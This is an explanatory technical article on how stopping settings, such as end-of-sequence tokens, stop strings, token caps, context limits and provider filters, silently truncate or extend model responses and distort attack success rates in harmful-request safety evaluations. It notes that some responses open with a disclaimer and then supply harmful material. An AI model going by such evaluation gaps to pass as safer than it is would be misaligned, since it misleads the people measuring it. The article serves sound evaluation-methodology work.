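# Stopping conditions and silent output truncation in generation-based safety evaluations

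## How a model's answer ends and how it becomes a safety score

A generation-based safety evaluation measures how often a language model writes harmful text when a prompt asks for it. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts and passes its responses to a harm judge, which is a rule, a classifier or a second language model that labels each response harmful or not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts whose responses the judge labels harmful. Developers use it to compare models and to check whether a change to a model has made it less safe.

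The safety score depends on where each response ends. Usually the model ends its response by generating a special closing token. But the evaluator's software can also cut the response off earlier, when it reaches a length limit or contains a chosen piece of text. The software may do this without raising an error, and the judge then labels the incomplete response.

### The generation loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of one. The software represents each token by a number, its identifier. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks either the top-scoring token (greedy decoding) or a random one, weighted by score (sampling). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers library, calls this autoregressive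 generation in its guide *Generation with LLMs*.

The generation loop does not stop on its own, because a model can produce a next token for any text, even one that already contains a complete answer.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model also just continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns a list of messages into one such sequence, with control tokens that mark who is speaking and, in many formats, where a message ends. Even models that share a base model can use different formats. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts instruction markers around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B, built on the same base model, puts a role marker before each speaker's message. For many models, the template also adds a generation prompt, the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without these tokens, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

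Training on chats in this format teaches the model to write the closing token, called the end-of-turn token, when its message is complete. Many models also have an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which marks the end of a whole text. The natural end of a response is the point where the model emits the token that closes it.

### What the software checks after each token

A closing token ends generation only if the software recognises it. The identifiers treated as stop signals form the EOS set, whose size varies by model. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide from a toolkit for converting and finalising models, lists three identifiers for Llama 3 Instruct (end of text, end of message and end of turn), two for the Qwen 3 chat models and one for the Llama 2 base model.

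According to the same guide, the generate() function in Transformers runs a list of tests after every token and ends the response as soon as any one of them returns true.

- **Is the newest token in the EOS set?** The test is plain equality between identifiers, with no partial or approximate matching. Transformers takes the set from a file called generation_config.json, or from an argument that the evaluator passes with the call. The tokenizer, the component that converts text to tokens and back, keeps its own record of the EOS token, but generate() never consults it. If the set is empty, the function leaves this test out and the response runs on until something else ends it.
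- **Does the text now contain a stop string?** A stop string is a piece of ordinary text, such as a newline, that the evaluator has chosen as an end signal. For this test the software has to decode the tokens into text and search it.
- **Has the response reached the token cap?** The cap is the largest number of new tokens the model may write, and evaluators usually set it through a parameter named max_new_tokens or max_tokens.

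An inference engine is the software that runs a model and produces its text. vLLM, a popular one, runs its stopping checks in a fixed order. If the evaluator has set a minimum length, these checks cannot end the response before it reaches that length. After that, vLLM compares the newest token with the EOS token, then with a list of other stop identifiers, and then checks the length. Because the length check comes after the token checks, a response whose closing token is token number 512 under a 512-token cap counts as stopped, not cut off. The first comparison uses only one EOS identifier, so a model with three closing tokens needs the other two on the list of stop identifiers.

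vLLM ends a response when the new tokens reach the cap, or when the prompt and response together reach the longest sequence the engine accepts. A long prompt can therefore end a response well before it reaches its cap. An evaluator who calls the engine directly without setting a cap gets the default of 16 tokens (according to vLLM's parameter reference), which is barely enough for a sentence. More rarely, Transformers can stop a response after a set time, and vLLM can stop one that has fallen into a repeating pattern.

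Reasoning models write a reasoning span before the answer, usually between special markers, and both parts can count toward the same token cap. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* defines its cap as an upper bound on visible output tokens and reasoning tokens combined. Under a cap of 1,000 tokens, a reasoning span of 900 leaves 100 tokens for the answer, and a span of 1,000 leaves none. vLLM has a separate parameter that limits only the reasoning span.

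### Finish reasons

When the loop ends, the software returns the text with a finish reason, a short label for why the response ended. Providers define these labels differently. In OpenAI's *Chat* reference, the label "stop" covers both a natural end and a match with a stop string. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* also uses one label for both, while Anthropic uses separate labels. vLLM has only three labels, "stop", "length" and "abort", but adds a second field that can hold the identifier or string that ended the response.

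| Software | Natural end | Stop string matched | Token cap reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | stop | stop | length |
| Google Cloud | STOP | STOP | MAX_TOKENS |
| Anthropic | end_turn | stop_sequence | max_tokens |
| vLLM | stop | stop, with detail in a second field | length |

OpenAI and Google return the label "stop" both when a model finishes its answer and when a stop string matches halfway through, so the label does not establish that the model finished.

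Safety evaluators also see labels for filtered or refused responses. OpenAI returns "content_filter" when its filters have removed content, and Google returns "SAFETY" when generation stopped over a potential safety violation. Anthropic has a label for responses in which the model declined the request. A response cut off by a filter is a different finding from a refusal by the model, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from the text alone.

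An evaluation script that checks only for errors will miss truncated responses, because these labels come with successful responses. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that every successful response includes a stop reason, whereas an error means that processing failed. Even a response that has filled the model's whole context window (the most text it can handle at once) is returned as a success with a label, and Anthropic advises treating it as truncated.

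### From response to score

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, laid out a pipeline that later evaluations have reused. The evaluator prepares test prompts, the model completes them, and a classifier judges the completions. Their definition of the score, for one behaviour, is

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here y is the behaviour under test, such as a particular kind of harmful request, and x_1 to x_N are the test prompts. The function f is the model and T is the number of tokens to generate, so f_T(x_i) is the model's response to x_i under that setting. The judge c returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The ASR is the sum of these labels divided by N. If N is 200 and the judge returns 1 for 30 responses, the ASR is 15%, and each label that flips changes it by half a percentage point.

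T is part of the formula, so changing it can change the text f_T(x_i), and with it the label, even when the model, prompt and judge stay the same. ASR at 64 tokens and ASR at 512 tokens therefore measure different quantities, and a score published without its T is incompletely specified. Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier work had not standardised T, and they fixed it at 512. T acts as a ceiling, so if a response ends naturally after 80 tokens, raising T from 512 to 1,024 does not change it.

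Their formula also assumes greedy decoding, which gives one completion per prompt for a given T. Evaluators who use sampling have to average over repeated draws. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which runs the HarmBench pipeline on reasoning models, uses three completions per test case.

The same evaluation has a second length limit, which is not in the formula. The models may write up to 16,384 tokens, but the pipeline then removes the reasoning span and gives the judge at most 1,024 tokens of the visible answer. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how running a model with fewer active expert modules affects safety, clips the final answer to 1,024 tokens for the Llama Guard 3 classifier and to 512 for the HarmBench classifier. A response can therefore end naturally and still reach the judge incomplete, and two judges can label different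 lengths of the same answer. Raising T does not prevent this, because the clipping happens after generation.

A pipeline for reasoning models also needs a rule for responses that contain no final answer. In *SafeStart*, the judges see the text after the marker that opens the final answer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, or the whole output if the marker is missing. With four experts active, GPT-OSS gave no final answer in 3 of 1,416 responses, too few for the rule to matter much. With two active, the count was 162, or about 11%, which is enough for the rule to affect the score.

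### One recipe, three endings

As a harmless example, suppose an evaluator asks a model for a lentil soup recipe, and a judge scores whether a reader could cook the soup from the response. If nothing cut the response off, the model would write an opening line, a list of ingredients, a six-step method, and then its end-of-turn token.

Suppose the token cap falls just after the last ingredient. The response is then truncated, meaning it stops before its natural end, and the software returns the text with the finish reason "length". If the evaluator's code reads that label, it can set the response aside or run the prompt again. If the code keeps only the text, the judge receives a list of ingredients, answers that nobody could cook from it, and returns 0. This is silent truncation, in which the cut raises no error and the evaluator scores the response as if it were complete. In the average,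 this 0 is indistinguishable from the 0 of a model that declined to give a recipe.

A stop string can cut the response at the same point. If the evaluator sets a blank line as the stop string and the model puts one between the ingredients and the method, the response ends there. The text is the same, but in this case OpenAI and Google report the finish reason as "stop".

The opposite fault can occur when the model's end-of-turn token is missing from the EOS set. The model writes the entire recipe and closes its message, but the software does not recognise the closing token and continues generating. In a chat, a new user message usually follows a closed assistant message, so the model may write one, perhaps a question about freezing the soup, then answer it, and so on up to the cap. A response that continues past its natural end in this way is a run-on response. Its finish reason is "length",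 the same as for the recipe without a method, although nothing is missing from this one.

### What disappears with the special tokens

Between generation and judging, the software converts the token identifiers back into text and usually drops the special tokens. By default, vLLM drops these tokens and removes any matched stop string from the output, though an evaluator can ask to keep the string. OpenAI also returns text without the stop string. This makes chats easier to read, but it removes the visible evidence an evaluator could use to see how the response ended.

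Two responses to the soup prompt can contain the same list of ingredients, one because the model ended its message there and the other because the cap cut it off. The only difference between their token sequences is the end-of-turn token at the end of the first. Once the software drops that token, the two texts are identical, so no judge can tell from the text which response was cut off.

A run-on response may leave more of a trace. Some chat templates, including one that Hugging Face uses as an example, put the speaker's role in an ordinary word after a special token. Removing the special tokens leaves that word behind, so "user" can appear on its own line between the recipe and the question about freezing. With a reasoning model, the marker that separates the reasoning from the answer may also be a special token. If so, the pipeline has to split the reasoning from the answer before it removes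 special tokens, or the judge will receive the two run together.

The finish reason and the raw token identifiers contain information missing from the cleaned text. Both come with the response, and the evaluator's code has to save them then because they cannot be reconstructed from the text.

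## How stopping conditions fail

Most stopping faults begin with a setting that was right for a different model or task. For example, a base model's end-of-sequence token stays in the configuration after someone turns the model into a chat model, or an evaluator copies a length limit meant for one-letter answers into a test that asks for a page of text. The software accepts these settings because they are valid, and the evaluator still gets a score.

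### An EOS set that does not match the model

A model saved for Transformers records its closing tokens in three files, which can disagree. The tokenizer's file holds the text of one closing token. The model's main configuration file holds one or more token identifiers, and so does generation_config.json, from which generate() takes its EOS set. The two configuration files overlap because Transformers 4.26 moved the generation settings into a separate file and kept the older fields for compatibility. According to Forgather, the library writes all three files when it saves a model, and they stop matching when someone later edits only one.

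Stopping conditions often fail when someone gives a base model a chat format by hand. They register a new end-of-turn token with the tokenizer, but generation_config.json still lists only the base model's EOS token. The model then ends its messages with a token that doesn't stop generation.

An evaluation script can cause the same fault even when the files are correct. An EOS token ID passed to a generation call replaces the whole EOS set for that call, so a script that passes only the tokenizer's EOS token discards the model's other closing tokens. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft chat model, in *IBBench-Light*.

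The benchmark has 144 short records, such as an email that contains a reference code and a one-line instruction. Each record appears in two prompts, which makes 288 responses. One prompt asks the model to carry out the instruction, and the other asks only for the reference code. The scorer strips whitespace, quotation marks and code fences, ignores case, and then requires an exact match with the expected answer. A pair of responses succeeds only if both are correct.

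For Phi-4-mini, the tokenizer's set of stop tokens contains one identifier, 199999, while the model's configuration lists two, 200020 and 199999. Zhou and colleagues ran all the prompts under each set with the same weights, greedy decoding and a cap of 32 tokens.

| Result | Tokenizer's set {199999} | Model's set {200020, 199999} |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that ended on a recognised closing token | 16 of 288 | 288 of 288 |
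| Responses that reached the cap | 272 of 288 | 0 of 288 |
| Instruction carried out correctly | 0 of 144 | 118 of 144 |
| Reference code reported correctly | 0 of 144 | 82 of 144 |
| Both correct | 0 of 144 | 62 of 144 |

With the tokenizer's set of stop tokens, generate() continued past token 200020 in all 288 responses, even though the model had closed its message each time. The extra text kept every response from matching the expected answer. An exact-match scorer rejects any extra text, so the fall to zero is the extreme case. A scorer that looked for the answer anywhere in the response would have been less affected.

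The 16 responses that ended on a recognised token are also run-on responses. They continued past token 200020 and happened to reach token 199999 before the cap. An engine such as vLLM would label them "stop", the same label it would give a response that ended properly.

The difference in paired success is 43.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 24.3 to 62.5. The interval is wide because the 144 records are variations on only 12 tasks. Zhou and colleagues had also used the tokenizer's EOS set in an earlier run, on a compressed version of the model, and Phi-4-mini had succeeded on 2 pairs. The EOS set may not explain that score. The model carried out 44.4% of the instructions correctly in the earlier run and none in the new run with the same set, so something else must have differed between the runs. Zhou and colleagues had not logged how the old responses ended, and they accept that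 they cannot reconstruct this from the new logs.

Running past the closing token is sometimes harmless. In *GGUF shows eos_token_id == separator_token_id == 1*, a discussion of converted files for the model Grok-2, a member of Unsloth AI replaces the chat model's closing token with another identifier as a demonstration. The model writes a greeting, then its usual closing token, then immediately the token that the software now recognises. The response is one token too long, but the extra token isn't visible once the software drops the special tokens.

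A model can also keep writing past its answer when the EOS set is correct, because it never learned to produce the EOS token. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) traces one such case to a training run in which the EOS token separated documents but did not count towards the training objective, so the run did not teach the model to produce it. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the model gave correct, well-formed answers and then kept writing, which looked like a loss of ability under the benchmark's strict rules on where an answer must end. Editing the configuration would not help, since the model does not emit the token that would stop generation.

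The opposite error is an EOS set, or a list of extra stop identifiers, that contains a token the model also uses mid-response. In *How to custom end token in vllm serve cli?*, a thread on the vLLM forum, a user gets a model to stop by passing token 198, the newline in that model's vocabulary, as a stop identifier. This is fine for a model that should give one-line replies, but in the lentil soup example it could end the response after "Here is a simple recipe:", and vLLM would report "stop".

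The cutoff point would also vary, because the software compares whole token identifiers and many tokenizers have a separate token for two newlines in a row. If a blank line follows the opening line, the response could therefore continue past that break and end after the first ingredient.

Deciding which tokens belong in the set takes some knowledge of the model. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), a paper on training one model from another that uses a different tokenizer, notes that GLM-Z1's stop tokens include role markers, such as those that introduce a user's turn and a tool's result. An EOS set copied from a Qwen model would miss them. Role markers are safe stops as long as the model writes them only after its own message. In an evaluation with tools, though, a response that ends at the tool marker may be only an intermediate step, yet it gets the same "stop" label as a final answer.

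llama.cpp, another inference engine, has built its set of stop tokens partly by matching token names against a list of common closing markers. A token with a matching name can then end a response even if the model uses it for something else.

### A stop string that appears too early

Newline stops come from evaluating base models, which have not been trained on chats. The evaluator shows the model several solved questions and then a new one. After answering it, the model tends to invent another question, so stopping at the first newline leaves just the answer. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), a comparison of two model designs, mentions that the EleutherAI harness, a widely used evaluation program, stops on newlines for TriviaQA. This loses nothing because the trivia answers are a few words long.

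*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models and found that a newline stop caused Qwen3.6, a reasoning model, to score 0.0% on all five tasks in RedSage-Bench. The benchmark has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, and its released code ends generation at the first newline or after 100 tokens. Qwen3.6 writes a newline near the start of its reasoning span, before any part of the answer, so generation stopped there and the answer extractor received an empty string.

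After the repair, Qwen3.6 averaged 85.9%, with task scores between 81.4% and 90.1%. The repair, as Berriche and colleagues describe it, consisted of these changes:

- They removed the newline stop, so that generation continued to the EOS token.
- They raised the token cap from 100 to 2,048, so that the reasoning span had room to close.
- They deleted the completed reasoning span before extracting the answer.

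Berriche and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of the gain comes from the stop string. In a worked example, they state that only the stop string differed between the two runs, but in their list of settings, they record that they evaluated the cap jointly with the stop string. If the cap did change, the 85.9-point gain comes from both changes together. A larger cap alone would not have helped, because the newline ended generation before the cap was reached. Removing the newline stop alone might have recovered only part of the score, since a reasoning span can easily exceed 100 tokens.

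Minimum response length may be another difference. Their standard configuration for locally served models requires at least 50 tokens per response, and vLLM ignores stop strings until a response reaches its minimum length. If only the repaired runs had this setting, it would also have contributed. The case clearly shows that a stop string can reduce a score to zero, but it does not isolate the effect of removing one.

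The stop string caused this failure in only one of the ten models. An evaluator who tried the code on a model that begins with the answer letter would have seen plausible scores and had no reason to look further. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks specified its stop sequences in its documentation, so reading the documentation would not have helped either.

Stop strings are more likely to truncate responses in safety evaluations, which ask for text that runs over many lines, than in multiple-choice tests. A newline stop would leave only the first line of almost every response, or nothing from a reasoning model. Other stop strings truncate fewer responses, and the truncation is harder to notice. For example, stopping on "Question:" keeps a base model from inventing new questions, but it will also cut off a chat model's answer that includes a list of questions.

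A stop string can also fail by never matching. An evaluator may enter the text of a special token as a stop string, but if the engine removes special tokens before searching the text, it won't find the string and generation will continue. The vLLM forum thread recommends stop identifiers for such cases.

### A cap that leaves no room for the answer

Evaluation code often sets token caps suited to short answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, explains that caps were originally used for tasks whose outputs were labels or short spans of text. The code for SecEval, another of the audited cybersecurity benchmarks, allows five tokens, enough for the letters A to D. An evaluator who reuses such code for open-ended prompts has to notice the cap and raise it.

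Output cut off by a low token cap usually ends mid-sentence. This truncation is easier to detect than truncation by a stop string, because its finish reason differs from that of a natural end.

A cap that suits one model can be too low for another. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) measured response lengths under a 5,000-token cap, including responses to ordinary requests from a public collection of conversations. Average lengths on these requests were 310 tokens for Claude Sonnet, 465 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1,301 for Qwen-3-8B and 1,933 for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure comes from the provider and probably includes hidden reasoning. Ordinary requests rarely took any model to 5,000 tokens. Under HarmBench's fixed 512-token cap, however, a typical Claude Sonnet response would fit, while an average Qwen-3-8B response would lose more than half its length. Harmful requests may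 produce different lengths, particularly where a model refuses in two sentences, so these averages are only a rough guide for safety evaluations.

A reasoning model can reach the token cap before it starts its answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), another book by Verma, describes this happening when an evaluator copies a cap from a setup without reasoning, where it was ample. Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports measurements from Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on and a cap of 256 tokens. Every response was cut off after 256 tokens of reasoning, before any answer. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the scorer found some correct answers in the unfinished reasoning.

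Default settings can cut answers short even when the evaluator's code has no mistakes. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how language and national identity affect models' answers, ran two reasoning models with their default deliberation settings and a fixed output limit. The model glm-5.1 gave a complete answer in about 23% of cases, and minimax-m2.7 did so in about 80%.

Much larger caps reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports truncation rates for eight models under a cap of 32,768 tokens. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, fewer than 1% of each model's responses reached the cap. On AIME, which has harder competition problems, the rates were 6.8% to 11.4% for the four reasoning models and 0.3% to 6.8% for the other four. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models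 on legal documents, used the same cap and reserved none of it for the answer. Its truncated responses each contained 32,768 tokens of reasoning and no final answer.

Some responses would not finish under any practical token limit. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reran some responses with a limit of about 64,000 tokens, and 67 of the 408 usable reruns still had no valid final answer. A model that has begun to repeat itself will keep generating until it reaches whatever limit the evaluator sets.

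The prompt also affects the risk. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of text generation from curated documents, found that 42 of 234 first attempts (17.9%) came back empty because the model had used its whole allowance on reasoning. Longer and noisier prompts led to longer reasoning, and so to more empty responses. If an evaluator compares two sets of prompts under one cap and one set makes the model reason for longer, that set will also lose more answers, and the difference in score will look like a difference in behaviour.

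After such a cut, the judge's input depends on how the software handles reasoning. A provider that hides the reasoning returns an empty string, while a locally run model returns its unfinished reasoning, which the pipeline is supposed to remove. But many chat templates put the marker that opens the reasoning span into the prompt, as *Beyond Token Alignment* shows for several model families. The response then has no opening marker, and if the cap cuts it off before the end of the reasoning, it has no closing marker either. A pipeline that looks for a matching pair of markers will pass the raw reasoning to the judge as if it were the answer.

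The finish reason should be "length" in all these cases, but users have reported unexpected behaviour on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user tested GPT-5 with low caps and found that the field that should explain an incomplete response was always empty, though it was filled in correctly with GPT-5-mini. *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used* describes a request that switched reasoning off and set a cap of 100 tokens. The model used all 100 on reasoning and returned an empty string, with the finish reason "length". These are individual reports about particular model versions, and OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour since, but they are a reason to test the label on each model before relying on it.

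### Limits outside the evaluation script

An evaluator can configure the EOS tokens, stop strings and token cap correctly and still receive incomplete text, because the inference engine and the provider have their own limits.

**Default caps** apply when the script doesn't set a cap. vLLM's default of 16 tokens is so low that an evaluator will probably notice it, but a higher default is easier to miss. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer describes calls to an OpenAI model that returned reasoning events and then no text. The developer found the cause only after noticing that every stalled response was exactly 2,048 tokens long, a limit their code had not set.

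**Minimum caps** imposed by a service can be just as damaging. SecEval's five-token cap was below the 16-token minimum for GPT-5.4 on Microsoft's Azure service. When Berriche and colleagues ran the benchmark, the service rejected all 2,189 requests with an error. The evaluation code hid the failure by saving each error message as though the model had written it. The answer extractor then searched those messages for the letters A to D and found enough accidental matches to give GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a cap of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

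Context windows can be smaller than the evaluator expects, because people who run models locally often set a shorter window than the model supports to save memory. Berriche and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 a window of 32,768 tokens, Llama-3.3 one of 8,192 and Gemma-4 one of 4,096. For one task they capped output at 8,192 new tokens, twice Gemma-4's entire window, so the cap could never have been what stopped that model.

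Conversations and agent tasks fill the context window gradually. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark in which vision-language models can explore a scene step by step, the model's context grows as an episode proceeds. With Gemma-4, 29.5% of these exploratory episodes overflowed the window. Overflow in such a test affects the longest episodes, so the ones that finish are not a representative sample.

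vLLM uses the label "length" for a full window as well as for the cap. Anthropic has a separate label, "model_context_window_exceeded". According to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, the label is on by default from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and users of earlier models have to request it. Its purpose is to let a user ask for the longest possible output without first working out how long the input is.

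Anthropic's API can also pause a response that uses tools. If the server-side tool loop reaches its iteration limit, the API returns the response with the stop reason "pause_turn", and the client must send the content back for the model to continue. An evaluation script that does not do this will pass an unfinished response to the judge.

**Dropped connections** can leave part of a response with no finish reason. Many scripts stream responses, receiving the text in pieces while the model writes it, and the finish reason comes at the end of the stream. If the connection fails before then, a script that has been joining the pieces together is left with plausible text and no finish reason. The same thing happens if the script closes the connection itself after a time limit or a set amount of text, and the engine cannot report a limit that exists only in the client. *Truncated Reasoning Under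 a Budget*, for instance, limited some Qwen models by counting characters as they arrived, with 115,200 characters standing in for 32,000 tokens.

Sometimes the cause of a failure cannot be determined. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, one request to Gemini Pro returned no answer and no token count, and the error record did not show whether the connection had failed or the software could not decode the response.

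**Provider filters** are the limit most specific to safety evaluation, since the prompts are designed to elicit the kind of text that the filters block. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes separate classifiers that examine responses from Claude 4 and later models while the model is writing them. If the classifiers detect a potential policy violation, the API ends the stream and returns the stop reason "refusal", with fields for the category and an explanation. The client keeps the text it has already received. The Chinese edition of the guide, *流式拒绝*, warns developers that the API adds no refusal message, so they have to write their own for the user.

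The judge can therefore receive the opening of a compliant answer that contains no words of refusal. The classifier stopped the output, and the model might otherwise have completed the request. The "refusal" label is easy to misread because Anthropic's general list of stop reasons describes it as Claude declining to respond. A refusal written by the model itself would normally end with "end_turn". An evaluator who counts "refusal" labels as refusals by the model is wrongly attributing the classifier's interventions to the model.

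Anthropic also advises developers to retry a refused request on a fallback model. This makes sense in a product, but an evaluation client that does it automatically would record the fallback model's response under the name of the model being tested.

Berriche and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off the providers' content filters for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that cybersecurity questions would not fail because of their subject. Not every customer can do this, and it changes what the evaluator measures. The score then applies to the model rather than to the service the public uses, which includes the filters and the interruptions they cause. Either can be the right thing to measure, provided the evaluator states which one the score refers to.

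The table shows how each fault appears in the text and the finish reason. Where it gives only "stop" or "length", other providers return equivalent values.

| Mechanism | Visible symptom | Reported finish reason |
|---|---|---|
| EOS set lacks the model's closing token | A complete answer followed by unrelated text or an invented turn | "length", or "stop" if a recognised token follows later |
| EOS set contains a token used in mid-response | Text ends early, often after a line or a section | "stop" |
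| Stop string matches too early | Text ends just before the string, or is empty | "stop"; "stop_sequence" at Anthropic |
| Cap too low for the answer | Text usually breaks off mid-sentence | "length" |
| Reasoning span uses up the cap | Empty text, or reasoning with no answer | "length"; missing in one user's tests of GPT-5 |
| Context window full | Text breaks off, mostly after long prompts or late in a conversation | "length" in vLLM; "model_context_window_exceeded" at Anthropic |
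| Provider's tool loop reaches its limit | Work on a task stops between steps | "pause_turn" at Anthropic |
| Service rejects the request | An error message saved in place of a response | None |
| Connection fails or client closes it | Partial text or none | None |
| Provider filter interrupts | The opening of an answer, with no refusal message at Anthropic | "refusal" at Anthropic; "content_filter" at OpenAI; "SAFETY" at Google |

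## Three views on how long a tested model should be allowed to write

An evaluator who avoids the faults described so far still has to decide how much text the model may write. Some evaluators give every model the same token limit, some let each response run to its natural end, and others use the limit of the product or service they are testing.

These disagreements are about limits that someone chose. If an evaluator deliberately caps responses at 512 tokens and publishes the cap, readers may object to the number, but they know what the score refers to. Other stopping points are accidental, as when the EOS set lacks the model's closing token or a newline stop is left over from a trivia test. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing how well models resist harmful requests, lists "incorrect or incomplete" closing tokens among the common problems in models distributed through Hugging Face.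 Its developers treat these as bugs and correct the special tokens by hand for every model they support.

An output cap chosen deliberately for one evaluation can be a fault in another, for example when someone copies a chat model's cap into a test of a reasoning model.

### One token budget for every model

Mazeika and colleagues set their 512-token standard in 2024 so that researchers could compare results. They had found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers. Changing only the number of generated tokens could move the ASR by up to 30%, so they considered comparisons across papers "effectively meaningless". When every evaluator uses the same token limit, a gap between two scores can't come from one of them letting the model write for longer.

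They also wanted a budget large enough for the metric to converge, meaning that more tokens wouldn't change the score much. Their definition of success makes this easier, because a response counts as harmful if the model does what the prompt asked or clearly tries to. An attempt is often obvious from the first few paragraphs, in which case the judge doesn't need the ending. They chose this definition to separate a model's willingness from its competence, so code with mistakes still counts.

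A fixed token budget also limits compute, which matters when evaluators collect many responses to each prompt. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) places models on a common difficulty scale by sampling 40 responses from each model to each test item. If each response ran 300 tokens longer, each model would generate 12,000 more tokens per item.

Shorter responses are also easier to reproduce. *AdversariaLLM* compared responses generated in batches with reference responses generated one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard batching method reproduced the 256-token reference 19% of the time, and the paper's own method did so 71% of the time. Once two runs differ by one token, everything after it can differ too, so a longer response has more chances to diverge.

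Some evidence suggests that a moderately short cap does little damage. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines how reliably researchers can sort training problems by difficulty. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of truncated responses from 9.6% to 3.2%. The sets of problems selected under the two caps had a Jaccard similarity (the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for two runs under the same cap. Raising the cap therefore changed the selection no more than repeating the evaluation did. These problems had checkable answers, though, and a harm judge may be more sensitive to a missing ending.

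The main drawback of a fixed budget is that the same cap truncates some models' responses more than others', because some models write much longer responses, as Feiglin and colleagues found. Tokenizers also differ, so 512 tokens from one model may hold more words than 512 from another.

A fixed cap can also reward a model for being brief. *GlyphBench* (2026), a set of training environments for language models, reports results on a separate collection of reasoning problems with a cap of about 32,000 tokens. The base model reached the cap in 22.55% of its responses and the trained model in 6.54%, while the average response fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Rewarding a model for finishing within its budget seems fair in a capability test, but in a safety test the same rule could make a model look safer because a long introduction uses up the budget before the harmful part.

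The 512-token standard also depends on the judge that Mazeika and colleagues chose it for. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines harm in more detail. It scores whether a response treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and, separately, whether it contains actionable information that would materially help someone carry it out. In two of its eleven hazard categories, privacy and sexual content, only the second score counts. A model can show its willingness in one sentence, but useful details may come much later, so a token limit that is long enough to detect an attempt may be too short to detect actionable help.

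### The whole response

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue for judging the full response, up to the model's closing token. They call this the most realistic threat model, since people mostly chat with models without tight limits on length. They also want evaluators to sample responses instead of using greedy decoding, so that the test resembles the way people use the model. They accept that there are arguments for fixed lengths and don't claim to have settled the matter.

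The best support for this view is that the opening of a response can give the wrong impression, which an evaluator can discover only by letting the model finish. Maple and colleagues describe responses that open with a refusal or a safety disclaimer and then provide material that advances the harmful aim. If the cap falls just after the disclaimer, the judge sees only a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues included such cases in a test that candidate judges had to pass. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model can also begin by complying and then "recover" into a safe response.

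Beyer and colleagues also found that some papers set the number of tokens the model generates, while others limit how many tokens the judge reads. The second method keeps the complete response, so a judge can read all of it later without another run of the model. But the score is no more realistic, because it is still based on only part of the response.

The obvious drawback of full responses is the computation they require. Beyer and colleagues estimate the computation for one automated testing method that needs up to 60 responses from the tested model and 60 from a second model for every prompt. At 500 tokens each, that is 60,000 forward passes (one run of a model for each new token), half of them by the tested model. If the tested model could write 16,384 tokens per response, as in the reasoning-model pipeline described earlier, its share could rise from 30,000 passes to almost a million.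 Most responses would end long before that limit, but the evaluator needs enough compute for those that don't.

The reruns in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* showed that even a very large cap leaves some responses unfinished. In practice, generating to the natural end means setting a cap so high that few responses reach it, and the evaluator still needs a policy for the ones that do.

Longer responses may also produce more false alarms. *TRACE* (2026) presents a detector that monitors a response as the model writes it and raises an alarm if its risk score crosses a threshold. A longer response gives the score more chances to cross that threshold. On one dataset, S-Eval, most of the false alarms came from the longest fifth of the safe responses, for both TRACE and the rival detector Kelp. The results on a second dataset were less uniform.

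A judge that reads a finished response once works differently, so the finding may not apply to it directly. Still, Maple and colleagues warn that their own evaluator's error may vary with response length, and it already labels 37.9% of safe responses as violations. If it mislabels long safe responses more often than short ones, judging whole responses would raise the ASR of wordier models even when their output is no more harmful.

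### The tested system's own limit

Evaluators seem to follow this approach more often than they defend it, but the argument for it is good. Suppose a shop's chat assistant always stops after 300 tokens. No customer will receive a longer message, so a score based on 2,000-token responses doesn't describe the product the shop offers. The cap may also be a safety measure. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers who build on its models, recommends limiting output tokens because this "helps reduce the chance of misuse". An evaluator who removes such a cap removes a safeguard, as Berriche and colleagues did when they switched off the providers' content filters.

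The MLCommons benchmark provides some indirect support. Maple and colleagues test systems only through the interface a user would have and assume nothing about what lies behind it, so they can test a complete product, with its filters and other controls, as well as a bare model. They don't discuss output limits in this context, but a product's token cap is part of what the user encounters, just as its filter is.

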